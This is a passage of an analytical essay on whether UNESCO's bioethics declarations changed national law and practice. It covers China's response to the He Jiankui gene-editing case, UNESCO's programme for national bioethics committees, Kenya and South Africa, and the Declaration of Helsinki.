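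Even so, *I.V.* is a point in the declaration's favour. Contrary to Richard Ashcroft's prediction, a court used it to strengthen a patient's claim, not to defend a lower standard. The case also suggests that such a text is most useful to judges when they have to apply a binding but vague right and have no regional treaty to fill in the details. European judges have the Oviedo Convention for this, so they need UNESCO's declaration less.

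### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. They were twin girls whose father had HIV. He Jiankui had altered the CCR5 gene in the embryos to make the children less vulnerable to the virus.

Article 5 of the 1997 declaration is more useful for judging this than the passage on germ-line intervention, which is too tentative to help much. Article 5 requires a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits before any research or treatment that affects a person's genome. Chinese rules were much stricter, as the Library of Congress explained in *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) within weeks of the announcement.

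| Text | What it prohibited | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO genome declaration, 1997 | No specific ban on germ-line editing | None |
| Health ministry measures on assisted reproduction, 2001, with their technical standards | Genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction | Fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for the institution; administrative punishment for those responsible |
| Guidelines on embryonic stem cell research, 2003 | Implanting embryos that researchers had genetically modified | None |
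| Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, December 2020 | Implanting edited or cloned embryos | Up to seven years in prison |

Both sets of Chinese rules came after the genome declaration, so it could have influenced them. But the rules went well beyond what UNESCO had asked for on this subject, and ministries in Beijing could find stricter models in European law. The opening article of the 2003 guidelines refers to internationally accepted principles of bioethics without naming any text.

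By October 2018, China had banned heritable editing and reproductive cloning, and it required informed consent and ethics committee review for research on people. Someone assessing China then would have rated it highly, and Baylis and her colleagues would have been right to count it among the countries that prohibit heritable editing. Yet China is the only country where a scientist is known to have broken such a ban.

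China lacked supervision and a serious penalty. Zou and colleagues write that the ethics committee at the institution concerned did not comply with the regulations. They also cite Chen Yongchuan, a Chinese professor of medicine, who found that members of such committees often held several other posts in the same institution and had no relevant training. The maximum fine in the 2001 measures was trivial for a well-funded laboratory, and it applied to the institution.

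Breaking the rules on gene manipulation was not a crime in itself, so prosecutors had to find another charge. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence, under Article 336 of the Criminal Law. Contributors to the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, called it "ridiculous" that the world's first case of heritable editing should end as a case of illegal medical practice. Another Hastings Center article raises the question of what the court would have done if the team had been licensed medical providers, since the offence covers unqualified people.

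The law then changed quickly. In May 2020 the legislature adopted a Civil Code with a new article on research involving human genes and embryos. In December 2020 it criminalised implanting edited or cloned embryos. In 2019 the government planned a national ethics committee for science and technology, which it set up in 2021. In 2023 several ministries extended the rules on ethical review to new technologies such as gene editing. Zou and colleagues see a general pattern in which offences that had appeared only in low-level regulations moved into laws.

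The scandal's influence on these measures needs the same scrutiny as a declaration's, and some of the measures were under way before the scandal broke. The science ministry submitted a draft of the regulations on human genetic resources in January 2016, although the premier did not sign them until May 2019, six months after the announcement. Work on the Civil Code also began years before the news of the twins, so the scandal can account for only one of its articles.

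The evidence that the He Jiankui case led to the new criminal offence is much stronger. The offence came 25 months after the announcement, covers almost exactly what He had done, and filled a gap that the trial had just exposed in public. Zou and colleagues also attribute it to the case. For the international background to the reforms, they cite reports by the World Health Organization and the American and British academies, not UNESCO, whose genome declaration was 23 years old when the offence was introduced.

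The scandal embarrassed the government abroad, gave officials a particular act to prohibit, and made the subject respectable for scholars, none of which the declaration could do. Zou and colleagues counted fewer than ten articles by Chinese academics on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in 2015 and 205 in 2019. Still, this doesn't show that scandals reliably produce laws, because people remember the scandals that did and nobody keeps track of the rest.

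Older rules can matter in a scandal because officials can cite them to condemn what happened. The Chinese authorities reportedly declared almost at once that the experiment "blatantly violated China's relevant laws and regulations", which they could not have done without the texts of 2001 and 2003. This is the best argument for having soft rules in place before a scandal, although the texts used in China were the ministries' own rather than UNESCO's.

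The scandal also produced law, mainly on genome editing. Zou and colleagues complain that the measures of 2001 and the guidelines of 2003 have not been updated in some 20 years, and that several agencies still share responsibility for genome editing with none in the lead. An ethics subcommittee issued new guidelines in July 2024, which foreign headlines such as *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* (2024) presented as a new ban. China had already prohibited the creation of gene-edited babies for more than 20 years. Zou and colleagues noticed a softer tone in the new guidelines, which set out the conditions under which clinical research might one day go ahead, but anyone counting new bans would have recorded them as a tightening.

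## National bioethics committees

Few statutes use the wording of UNESCO's bioethics declarations, but there is a stronger case that UNESCO created institutions. Since the 2005 bioethics declaration, it has helped governments set up national bioethics committees, and it put more organised effort into these than into any other part of following up the declarations.

### Why UNESCO chose committees

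Article 19 calls for committees "at the appropriate level", which need not be national. In *Assisting Countries in Establishing National Bioethics Committees* (2011), ten Have, Dikenou and Feinholz read this as covering national, regional, local and institutional committees. UNESCO concentrated on national committees, which about a quarter of its member states had in 2005.

Some countries had national bioethics committees before the UNESCO declaration. The United States created a national commission in 1974, and France set up Europe's first national committee in 1983. From 1992 the Council of Europe sponsored a conference that helped other European countries set up their own. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) points out that poorer countries had no such regional sponsor, but that the UNESCO declaration urged them to create committees.

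UNESCO saw a national bioethics committee as a step towards legislation. A standing committee can draft guidelines, comment on bills and remind ministers about bioethics, work for which a declaration provides no staff in the countries that adopt it. UNESCO's 2017 evaluation calls national committees "the most important intermediary bodies" for carrying out its texts. A government can also set up a committee more easily than it can pass a law, often without asking parliament.

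### How the assistance programme works

The programme, called Assisting Bioethics Committees, has six steps:

1. A government asks UNESCO for help.
2. UNESCO works out what the country already has, such as ethics experts, university courses, review committees and relevant laws.
3. An exploratory mission meets the ministries and other interested bodies, and they agree on a plan.
4. The government launches the committee and signs a memorandum of understanding with UNESCO.
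5. UNESCO trains the committee for three years. The first year covers working methods, record-keeping and the secretariat, the second covers bioethics itself, and the third covers subjects chosen for local needs.
6. The new committee forms a partnership with an older one abroad, usually during the second year of training.

Three outside experts do the training, most of them current or former members of UNESCO's advisory bodies. They work unpaid and UNESCO covers their expenses, which keeps the programme cheap. According to UNESCO's 2017 evaluation, three years is too long for the programme, because committee members change so often that many of those trained in the first year have left before the end. There is rarely any support afterwards, except in Latin America.

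### What the programme produced

UNESCO first set a modest target of new committees in 12 member states, according to *Meeting to discuss the establishment of the National Bioethics Committee* (2007), a report on a mission to Ghana. UNESCO visited 14 countries between 2007 and 2009. By November 2011 nine of them had set up a committee and six had signed memoranda.

*International Capacity‐Building Initiatives for National Bioethics Committees* (Gefenas and Lukaseviciene, 2017) lists 18 countries that established committees as a result of the programme. Côte d'Ivoire doesn't fit, because its committee dates from 2002, three years before the declaration. The other 17 countries, which include Kenya, established theirs between 2007 (Guinea, Madagascar and Togo) and 2015 (Comoros).

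Gefenas and Lukaseviciene's list also helps explain why UNESCO's evaluators reported 19 new committees in 2015 alone, which seemed too high. The evaluators placed 11 of the 19 in Africa. The list has 11 African countries too, but only one committee from 2015. The 19 is therefore probably the total since the programme began, which someone copied from a brochure as if it covered a single year.

Eleven of the 17 committees appeared in 2007–2009 and six in the following six years. None appeared in 2012 or 2013, when the financial crisis cut UNESCO's spending on bioethics activities by about four-fifths. This is what one would expect if the programme helped create committees, but it may be a coincidence, because the numbers are small and a committee can take years to set up.

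The latest detailed budget appears to be for 2016–2017. UNESCO planned to spend $5.6 million over the two years on bioethics and the ethics of science together, about 70% of it on staff. That left $1.7 million for activities, or less than $9,000 per member state, which also had to cover teaching courses and advisory bodies. Headquarters had six people for the whole programme. The only field office specialist who worked full-time on bioethics was in Montevideo, and respondents to the evaluation thought the programme had done best in Latin America.

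### How many countries have a committee

*Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found 124 committees in 100 countries. Taken at face value, these figures show that the share of countries with a committee rose from a quarter in 2005 to about half in 2019. The data run to November 2019, and no later worldwide count seems to exist as of December 2026.

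But the count included any committee that had been active since 2010, even if it had since closed, and non-governmental bodies such as Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics. It also included 41 committees that mainly review individual research projects and 12 that write research policy. Only 50 worked on bioethics generally, and another 16 combined two or more functions. Fifty committees would cover at most about a quarter of UNESCO's members, and 66 about a third. Coverage therefore either doubled after 2005 or hardly changed, depending on which kinds of committee the 2005 figure includes.

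Asking governments gives a higher count of national committees than looking for evidence of activity. Abou-Zeid, Afzal and Silverman (2009), in *Capacity mapping of national ethics committees in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*, sent a questionnaire to the World Health Organization's office in each of 22 countries. Seventeen replied, and 15 said they had a national committee. Ten years later, Hummel and colleagues found only seven or eight committees in the same region. They searched in English, French and Spanish, so they may have missed committees with only an Arabic website, but that probably doesn't explain why they found only about half as many.

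### Telling a working committee from one on paper

An assessor can use six tests to tell the two apart. The right-hand column gives the answers that Köhler and colleagues received in early 2018 from 87 of the 146 national committees they contacted.

| Test | Evidence to ask for | Answers in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The statute or decree | 46 rest on a legal act, 41 on a government decision |
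| Budget | Accounts that name the sources | Median of 90% from the government |
| Secretariat | A list of paid posts | 79 have a secretariat; 12 of 77 have enough staff |
| Meetings | Dated minutes | Median of 8 a year |
| Opinions issued | The published texts | Median of 2; 21 committees made no recommendation to government in 2017 |
| Opinions answered | A minister's reply, or a change to a bill | No direct data; median of 1 contribution to health laws or regulations |

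The first three tests show whether a committee could work, and the last three whether it does. Köhler and colleagues believe, based on European experience rather than their survey results, that committees with a basis in law last longer. This is plausible, since a minister can revoke a decree more easily than a statute.

Most committees meet often enough, but their record of issuing opinions is much weaker. One likely reason is that many spend their meetings reviewing research projects. Of the 74 that described their funding, 26 received fees for such reviews. A committee could therefore meet eight times a year to review research and still give the government no advice on policy.

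The table probably makes the committees look better than they are, because they described themselves and the 59 that did not reply are likely to include the least active. Among those that replied, only 35 expressed no concerns about their independence, and governments appointed the members of 61.

Published opinions are the easiest of these tests to apply from a distance. Hummel and colleagues collected 1,108 opinions, going back to 1975. European committees wrote 810 of them and African committees wrote 14, fewer than one per committee in the region. At least 60 of the 100 countries with a committee had no opinion in the collection. The collection included only texts available in English, French or Spanish, which explains some of the gaps, but English or French is an official language in most of Africa. Some committees may advise ministers privately or lack a working website. A committee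 that publishes nothing can still be useful to a minister, but it does not fulfil the part of Article 19 on public debate.

The number of opinions a committee publishes is a poor measure of quality, and the British and German committees write a few long reports while the French and Belgian ones write many short ones. Whether a committee responded to the Covid-19 pandemic is more informative, because every committee faced the same urgent question. Within two months of the pandemic's declaration, a Council of Europe website listed advice from 15 national committees. Köhler and colleagues found that committees in many poorer countries were much less visible, although a network that UNESCO convened in Latin America did produce advice on research.

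### Fourteen years in Nigeria

Nigeria shows how slowly the programme can move even when a government has asked for help. *Content development footprints for the establishment of a National Bioethics Committee* (Princewill, Jegede and colleagues, 2021) describes the process from the inside. UNESCO held a first meeting in Abuja in 2009, at the government's invitation, with about 30 participants. It called a second meeting in 2017 to review the country's progress, but nobody had done anything new since the first.

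The work then sped up. The national biotechnology agency organised a third meeting with more than 100 people, and by December 2019 it had sent a policy framework to the science ministry. The working groups had interpreted bioethics very broadly, including topics such as cybercrime, religious tolerance and "mode of dressing". The committee still did not exist in 2021. Voice of Nigeria's *Nigerian government inaugurates national bioethics committee* reports that the head of the biotechnology agency said at the inauguration that efforts to create the committee had begun 14 years earlier, which puts the event in 2023.

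UNESCO's influence on Nigeria's committee is unusually clear. Princewill, who ran UNESCO's bioethics unit, complained in The Guardian Nigeria's *‘Lack of national bioethics committee depriving Nigeria’s assistance from UNESCO, others’* that without a committee the country was missing out on help and remained an observer at UNESCO's bioethics meetings. Her article with Jegede and colleagues states that the 2005 declaration is binding on all member states. This is wrong, though believing or claiming it may help an official get more done.

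Governments have a reason to set up a bioethics committee even if it never gives any advice, because they need one to get UNESCO's assistance and a seat at its meetings. Nigeria's committee also has a problem of independence. By the time UNESCO's training took place in December 2024, its chairman was the head of the biotechnology agency, according to Voice of Nigeria's *Nigeria, UNESCO Partner to Advance Bioethics Development*. The agency exists to develop biotechnology, so its head is poorly placed to give a disinterested opinion on it. TV360 Nigeria reported that the memorandum with UNESCO, which was supposed to come before the training, was still only planned after the committee had been set up.

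Nigeria already had a national committee for health research, dating from 2007. Princewill and colleagues trace it to the scandal over a trial that the drug company Pfizer ran in Kano during a 1996 meningitis epidemic, rather than to any declaration.

### Where committees failed

Some of the committees that UNESCO helped had no premises, and ministries ignored others. Some depended on the government that had created them and had little other support if that government lost interest. Köhler and colleagues suspect that many governments agreed to a committee, perhaps under international pressure, without intending to fund it properly.

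Ministries have also fought over which of them should host the committee, as in Mauritius. The host provides the offices and often the staff, so it has considerable influence over what the committee discusses. UNESCO's evaluators found that in some countries the rivalry damaged cooperation among committee members.

The UN agencies also disagree on the question. UNESCO prefers a ministry with a broad mandate, such as education, while the World Health Organization (WHO) considers the health ministry the logical place. The WHO's preference is far more common in practice. In the 2018 survey, 48 committees had ties to a health ministry and ten to an education ministry, though two of the three researchers had worked at the WHO and their contacts may have leaned toward health ministries. The choice affects the committee's work. A committee in a health ministry will naturally deal with hospitals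 and drug trials, but under Article 19 it should also assess new science and technology. Only six of the 15 committees that Abou-Zeid and colleagues counted in the Eastern Mediterranean did any work on that subject.

### Two UN agencies, one job

The WHO's work on national committees overlaps with UNESCO's in several places. Both agencies have trained committees in the Eastern Mediterranean. Since 2004, the WHO has provided the secretariat for the Global Summit of national committees, which the American and French committees started in 1996. Attendance grew from 18 countries that year to 100 in 2016. For the April 2024 summit in San Marino, the *14th Global Summit agenda* (2024) lists video messages from the WHO's director-general and from UNESCO's assistant director-general for the social and human sciences.

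The WHO and UNESCO also each built a directory of committees and then neglected it. The WHO launched its database in 2011 and last updated it in 2015. UNESCO's directory was part of the Observatory. Hummel and colleagues had to search the web themselves to get a reliable count.

The UN Inter-Agency Committee on Bioethics, founded in 2003 with UNESCO as its secretariat, is meant to prevent this sort of duplication. Its members told UNESCO's evaluators that its annual meetings were useful for exchanging information. But only four of the 16 members answered the survey, and the evaluators could see no common UN approach to any declaration.

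The overlap between UNESCO's work and the WHO's makes it harder to credit UNESCO with a particular committee. If both agencies trained the committee's members and its chair attended a WHO summit, the date of UNESCO's visit is much weaker evidence of UNESCO's influence. UNESCO's role is clear at least in Nigeria.

### Teaching ethics

UNESCO's other programme for putting the 2005 declaration into practice trains university ethics teachers, under Article 23. UNESCO estimates that the programme gave 30 courses to 560 graduates from 60 countries between 2010 and 2016. About 31 universities introduced UNESCO's core curriculum in bioethics, a set of teaching materials based on the declaration.

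There is little evidence that the courses achieved strong results. UNESCO did not systematically track whether graduates went on to teach ethics, and the evaluators found only anecdotes. Only 98 people had joined the online network for former students. Most of the trainers came from Western universities, except in Latin America. Demand for places was high, but the courses were free, and teachers may have applied for reasons other than planning to teach ethics.

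The curriculum seems to have been the better investment. Respondents to the evaluation rated it the most effective part of the teaching programme, partly because a university can use it with little help from UNESCO. But counting the universities that have introduced it, like counting the countries that have set up committees, doesn't measure its effect. Someone still has to find out how many students take the course and whether it changes how they treat patients or research subjects.

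### Achievement or substitute

Defenders of the declarations regard the committees as the main achievement, and they have a good case that the declarations led countries to create them. Seventeen countries set up a committee after the declaration with help from a programme designed for that purpose. An official in Nigeria said publicly that UNESCO was a reason to have one. There is no comparable evidence that the declarations led to the bans on germ-line editing or the laws on genetic discrimination.

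Critics answer that a government can set up a committee instead of passing laws, then say it has carried out Article 19 while giving patients and research subjects no new rights. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene worry about committees that exist "merely to comply formally" with the recommendation. They add that open debate about bioethics may be impossible in authoritarian countries, or those where a single religious view dominates, whatever the committee's statute says.

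The critics assume that these governments would otherwise have passed laws, which is hard to show. A ministry that cannot provide its committee with a meeting room probably had no plans to draft a bill. The criticism applies more strongly to UNESCO, which chose committees because it expected them to lead to legislation. Researchers could test that expectation by listing the bioethics laws each of the 17 countries has passed since its committee began work and asking the drafters what the committee contributed, but nobody seems to have done this. The declaration did produce committees, but their effect on law is unknown and probably small.

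Some national committees review research projects, which gives them work even when no minister asks for their advice. Slovenia's committee reviews most of the country's biomedical research, and Lithuania's reviews studies that involve several centres. Critics object that a national advisory body should not approve individual projects. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene think reviewing them may strengthen a committee's position in a small country with little money for bioethics. Members get regular work and sometimes fees, and researchers cannot ignore a committee whose approval they need.

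## Kenya and South Africa followed from 2005

Adèle Langlois, who teaches politics at the University of Lincoln, went to Kenya and South Africa to ask the people who write and apply the rules what they had done with the UNESCO declarations, something that counts of committees and statutes don't show. She returned some years later to ask again. Her book, *Negotiating Bioethics* (2013), is the most detailed account of what became of the declarations inside particular countries.

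### Two visits, six years apart

Langlois did her first interviews in 2005–6, around the time the General Conference adopted the bioethics declaration. She did a second round in 2011–12 and followed it with a small questionnaire. She spoke to policymakers, geneticists, ethicists, and people in industry and civil society groups, and did fieldwork in France and Britain.

The best feature of the study's design is the six-year gap between its two rounds. Langlois recorded the starting point herself, so she didn't have to rely on officials' memories of the earlier rules, as an evaluator who visited only once, ten years after a declaration, would. Six years is also long enough for a ministry to write guidelines or appoint a committee, though it may be too short for a statute.

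South Africa's 1996 constitution already gave everyone the right to refuse to take part in medical or scientific experiments, and the country's Medical Research Council had published ethics guidelines since the 1970s. Kenya had no national bioethics committee, and its science council had not issued guidelines on biomedical research until 2004. If the declarations were to make a difference in either country, it was more likely to be Kenya.

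### Who had heard of the declarations

Langlois asked 53 people with no connection to UNESCO about the declarations. Twelve knew the texts reasonably well, 18 had come across them only peripherally, and 23 had never encountered them.

Langlois was right to count people who had worked with UNESCO separately, because they would be expected to know its declarations. The figures still probably overstate general awareness, since she sought out people whose work touched on genetics, ethics or health policy. An ordinary hospital doctor would be less likely to have heard of a UNESCO text. The bioethics declaration was brand new during the first round, so ignorance of it means little, but the genome declaration was already eight years old.

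The questionnaire was about use, which is a harder test than awareness. Of the fifteen people who answered it in 2012, only two used the UNESCO declarations. Eleven used the Declaration of Helsinki, nine used the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), and seven used the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that an American national commission published in 1979. The Belmont figure is the most surprising, because neither Kenya nor South Africa had any part in writing that report, while both governments had helped to adopt the UNESCO declarations.

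With only 15 answers, two users would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 2% and 40%, even if the sample had been random, which it was not. The comparison with Helsinki is firmer because the same people answered about both texts. At most two of the 11 Helsinki users could also have used UNESCO's declarations, so at least nine used Helsinki but not UNESCO's declarations.

Researchers can follow a rule without knowing where it came from. If a government writes UNESCO's principles into its national guidelines, a hospital committee that follows the guidelines is applying the declaration whether or not its members have read it. The questionnaire cannot rule this out. But any influence had to come through national rules, so the important question is what happened in the bodies that wrote them.

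### Kenya: the commission and the council

UNESCO normally deals with a country through its national commission, a liaison office that is usually part of the education ministry. Langlois found that Kenya's commission was in a different ministry from the National Council for Science and Technology, which regulated research. UNESCO's official contacts therefore had no authority over research.

South Africa has the same problem. Its UNESCO commission is also attached to the education department, while the health department is responsible for the law on medical research. A declaration can easily stay in the office that receives it, because nobody there has a reason to act on it and, unlike a recommendation, it doesn't have to be passed on.

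Kenya formed its National Bioethics Committee in light of the 2005 declaration, with help from UNESCO's assistance programme. The evidence for this link is stronger than the dates alone, because Langlois had visited before the committee existed and could ask about its origins while people still remembered them.

Kenya also began to accredit research ethics committees. By July 2012 it had accredited 12 of an estimated 30 to 35, so between 60% and two-thirds of the committees approving research on Kenyans had not yet met the national standard. Still, accrediting committees goes further than announcing a national one, because someone has to visit hospitals and universities to check how their committees work.

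The declaration probably influenced the creation of Kenya's national committee, but it may have played only a small part in the accreditation that followed. Article 19 does not mention accreditation. Kenya also hosts a great deal of foreign-funded medical research, and the funders generally insist on ethics review.

### What Kenya built afterwards

Kenya is a good test of UNESCO's expectation that national committees would lead to legislation, because its parliament passed a major law on research in early 2013, when the National Bioethics Committee was already at work.

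Kenya's *Science, Technology and Innovation Act* (2013), which Kenya Law publishes with later amendments, replaced the old council with a National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation (NACOSTI), which accredits research institutes and approves scientific research. Anyone who does research without a required licence faces a fine of up to five million shillings (nearly $60,000 at the time), up to four years in prison, or both. Licence holders must follow a code of ethics set by regulation, and NACOSTI can close an institute that breaches its standards. The act exempts research within university programmes from the licence, a large exception because universities do much of the country's research.

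There is little sign of UNESCO's influence here. The body of the act does not mention bioethics, informed consent or any UNESCO declaration. It does bar licences for research that might harm the environment or a community's culture, or exploit the community's traditional knowledge. The 2005 declaration also refers to the environment, cultural diversity and traditional knowledge, but Kenya's 2010 constitution, which protects indigenous knowledge too, is a much more obvious source for a Kenyan drafter.

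The act does not guarantee the national committee's existence either. Under section 27, the commission "may set up committees" as it sees fit, so it can also replace or rename them, and it seems to have done so. NACOSTI's *Guidelines for Conduct of Biomedical Research* (2026) credits the National Bioethics Committee with revising Kenya's earlier guidelines. NACOSTI lists several university academics and a clergyman from Nairobi Baptist Church among that committee's members, which is the sort of mixed membership that Article 19 calls for. But NACOSTI's *Guidelines for Accreditation of Institutional Scientific and Ethics Review Committees in Kenya* (2026) assigns the national role to a National Scientific and Ethics Committee, which is probably the same committee renamed or its successor.

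Most of that committee's eight functions concern research. It gives expert advice on accreditation, helps monitor the accredited committees and reviews studies that NACOSTI refers to it. It also has a broader function, which is to provide a forum for "informed debate on ethical issues of public concern". This is close to Article 19's provision on public debate, and may be what remains of the declaration in Kenya's current rules. It would be easy to check whether the committee has held any such debates.

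NACOSTI's *Accredited Institutional Scientific and Ethics Review Committees (ISERCs) in Kenya* (2026) lists 59 accredited committees, almost five times as many as in July 2012. Some of the increase comes from a wider scope. By the list's descriptions, 48 of the 59 handle health or biomedical research, one of them only on animals, and the other 11 cover subjects such as social or environmental science. The number relevant to a patient in a drug trial has therefore roughly quadrupled. Even if every committee that existed in 2012 has since been accredited, at least 24 of the 59 are new or were missing from the earlier estimate.

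The growth may also have come late. In *Preventing ethics dumping* (2020), Chatfield, Schroeder and colleagues still described the number of accredited committees as relatively low, and thought that this and a lack of resources limited Kenya's capacity for review, though they called its system of research governance sophisticated. Ethics dumping means doing in a poorer country a study that a richer one would forbid or severely restrict.

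NACOSTI now sets detailed conditions for accrediting ethics committees. A committee needs at least seven members, including an advocate of the High Court and a layperson from outside the institution, and the institution's managers may not sit on it. A new committee must train with an established one before it can start work. Accreditation lasts three years, and NACOSTI can suspend a committee that fails to submit its annual report or withdraw accreditation if the host institution interferes with its decisions. A declaration leaves out these tests of whether a committee works, but in Kenya a regulator applies them.

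The 59 committees should not be counted as a result of the 2005 declaration. About two-thirds of them belong to universities or their teaching hospitals, so the growth of Kenyan higher education may explain many of them. The chapters that set the conditions refer to Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running drug trials, but not to UNESCO. The Gates Foundation, which pays for many clinical trials in Africa, supported the work on the guidelines.

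UNESCO is still involved in Kenya, though. In March 2023 the country's UNESCO commission and NACOSTI held a three-day course for members of research ethics committees, according to Egerton University's *Workshop Creates Awareness on UNESCO Chair on Bioethics' Role* (2023). The university's UNESCO-sponsored chair in bioethics also took part. More than 17 years after UNESCO adopted the declaration, the two bodies that Langlois found in separate ministries were at least organising courses together.

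### South Africa: a law that was already written

South Africa's main law on the subject, the National Health Act of 2003, set up a National Health Research Ethics Council and requires institutions that do health research to have a registered ethics committee or access to one. The act is two years older than the bioethics declaration, so it was not a response to Article 19, even though the country's current system appears to comply with that article very well. The General Conference adopted the genetic data declaration only in October 2003, too late to have much effect on the drafting. The genome declaration came early enough, but Langlois found that UNESCO had little influence on the act.

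The regulations under the act are a fairer test of the declarations' influence. An act of this kind leaves much of the detail to the health minister, and the regulations came into force only in 2012, so officials had nine years in which they could have drawn on all three declarations. Langlois asked people involved in the drafting whether the declarations had helped, and they disagreed.

The drafters' disagreement shows a weakness of interviews. If Langlois had spoken to only one of them, she would have received a clear answer that might have been wrong. Both answers could be honest. One drafter may have read the declarations for background while the other worked from existing South African guidelines, and neither would necessarily know what the other had used. Early drafts of the regulations might settle the matter. Without them, one can say only that the declarations may have helped a little,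 since the drafters would probably have agreed if the declarations had supplied an important provision.

The delay also affects how to date South Africa's compliance. A database would list the act under 2003, but some of the rules needed to implement it did not take effect until 2012. A study that ended in 2010 would therefore have counted protections that were not yet in effect.

### The 2024 guidelines on genome editing

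In 2024 a routine update of South Africa's national guidelines on ethics in health research led to a dispute over heritable genome editing. The draft released for public comment in 2023 did not mention the subject. A later draft, early in 2024, added a section on it and allowed only a short time for comments. The final version appeared in May 2024 and attracted almost no attention.

That changed in October, when Baylis and Hasson (2024), in *South Africa amended its research guidelines*, warned that the new wording seemed to make South Africa the first country to explicitly permit creating genetically modified children. Both had worked on the worldwide policy count, which found no country that explicitly permitted it. BioNews' *South Africa may allow heritable human genome editing* reported more cautiously that the guidelines did not explicitly allow such research but were much less stringent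 than earlier guidance from the World Health Organization and UNESCO.

The legal dispute is over section 57 of the National Health Act, which forbids anyone to manipulate genetic material, including that of embryos, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". The act defines reproductive cloning unusually broadly, as manipulating genetic material "to achieve the reproduction of a human being". On one reading, this covers a doctor who edits an embryo and implants it, so the act bans heritable editing. On the other, the act does not address heritable editing, because the editing is meant to change a trait and not to achieve reproduction, which would happen anyway. Those who take the second view infer that editing is lawful. Their opponents reply that when a statute does not address something legislators never envisaged, the rest of the statute and its purpose must still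 guide the answer.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing* attributes the permissive reading to a small group of academics, notably Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal. In 2023, Thaldar published an article calling the coming update a "golden opportunity" to legislate on the subject. The Center, where Hasson is associate director, opposes heritable editing, so it was a party to the dispute. A medical journal also published a defence of the council's text, *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (2025).

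The council rejected the permissive reading. In a November statement reported by Daily Maverick (2024), its chair, Penelope Engel-Hills, wrote that neither the act nor the guidelines legalised heritable editing for therapy "in any way", though she conceded that the wording might have caused confusion. BioNews' *Germline genome editing should be prohibited say South African research society* reports that the 120 members of the Southern African Society for Human Genetics asked for the potential loopholes to be closed. Council members heard their concerns at a meeting that December and agreed to start changing the text. By July 2025 the council had withdrawn the whole section and put in a short note that the subject needed more consultation. As of December 2026, no replacement appears to have followed.

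UNESCO's declarations had almost no part in this. The South African critics cited the health act, the statement of a 2023 international summit on genome editing, and reports by the World Health Organization and the national science academies. The genome declaration would not have helped them much, because it does not prohibit germ-line interventions. The health act, despite its ambiguities, was a far stronger obstacle.

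The episode also shows how quickly a policy survey can go out of date. Someone who classified South Africa by its guidelines would have found nothing on the subject in 2023, an apparent permission in 2024, and a note that further consultation would follow in 2025. The act did not change in that time, and guidelines cannot override it. An assessor should therefore start with the statute and treat a change in the guidelines as a change in the law only if the statute allows it.

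The confusing section came from South Africa's national ethics council, which is slightly uncomfortable for UNESCO. The council had a basis in statute and was the kind of body that Article 19 calls for, but it published a text on one of the most contested subjects in bioethics without consulting widely. The text was corrected because outsiders complained.

### Why the two countries differed

The declarations had a visible effect in Kenya and hardly any in South Africa. Langlois's evidence suggests that the effect depended on who received them, whether anyone was rewriting the law at the time, and what rules each country already had.

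Each country's existing rules seem to have mattered most. Kenya lacked a national committee, and the declaration gave officials a reason to create one, with UNESCO willing to help. South Africa already had a constitutional right to informed consent, a new health act and its own guidelines, so UNESCO's general principles added little. A declaration may therefore have the most effect in countries with few rules, though these are often the countries with the least money to enforce new ones.

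Timing seems to matter less than one might expect. South Africa's act came too early for the 2005 declaration, but its regulations could still have drawn on it for years afterwards, and the drafters disagreed about whether UNESCO's texts had been useful. When Kenya's parliament passed its science act, the declaration was more than seven years old and a bioethics committee was in place. The timing should have been ideal, yet UNESCO's principles hardly appear in the act. A declaration can influence a law that is still being written, but only if someone involved in the drafting wants to use it.

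The recipient therefore matters, because a text sent to a liaison office reaches the drafters only if somebody passes it on. Somebody in Kenya evidently did, although the result was a committee rather than a statute. UNESCO could easily improve the odds by sending each text to the ministry that regulates the subject as well as to the national commission.

Two countries are too few to establish any of this. Kenya and South Africa differed in several respects at once, so comparing their outcomes cannot reveal which difference was decisive. Both are English-speaking African countries with a lot of international medical research, where people are unusually likely to know the Declaration of Helsinki and the American rules. A similar study in Latin America, where Mexico and Chile copied UNESCO's wording into their laws, might well have found more people who used the declarations. The interviews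 are also old. The evidence for what has happened since 2012 comes from statutes, guidelines and news reports, and nobody seems to have asked the people who wrote Kenya's 2013 act or South Africa's 2024 guidelines whether they consulted a UNESCO declaration.

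## Why research practice follows the Declaration of Helsinki

Far more of the people Langlois questioned in Kenya and South Africa worked from the Declaration of Helsinki than from UNESCO's declarations, although no assembly of states ever adopted Helsinki. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, wrote it in 1964 and has revised it many times, most recently in October 2024. Parums (2024) points out in *The 2024 Revision of the Declaration of Helsinki* that the declaration was never a legal document and that the WMA has no legal authority.

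The same is true of the CIOMS research guidelines, which explain how to apply Helsinki's principles, especially in poorer countries. Researchers later preferred these guidelines to UNESCO's declarations, even though UNESCO had co-founded CIOMS with the World Health Organization in 1949.

A researcher who ignores Helsinki breaks no treaty but may be unable to start a trial, fund it, use it to get a drug approved or publish the results. Most of Helsinki's influence on daily practice comes from gatekeepers, the bodies that can withhold these things.

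### The gatekeepers

The first gatekeeper is the research ethics committee. In 1966, the US Public Health Service began requiring committee review of the research it funded. The WMA added independent committees to Helsinki only in 1975, so the practice did not originate there, though Helsinki probably helped spread it to other countries.

Drug regulators did the most to make researchers follow Helsinki. In 1975 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the 1964 text into its regulation on foreign drug trials, as the agency later recounted. Companies that wanted to use such a trial to get a drug approved had to show that it followed Helsinki or local law, whichever protected participants better. This gave them a commercial reason to follow a code written by doctors, because approval let them sell in what UNC's *The FDA and Helsinki* calls the "lucrative American market". But the regulation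 covered only foreign trials run outside the FDA's system of advance permission, and the agency never required trials in the United States to follow Helsinki.

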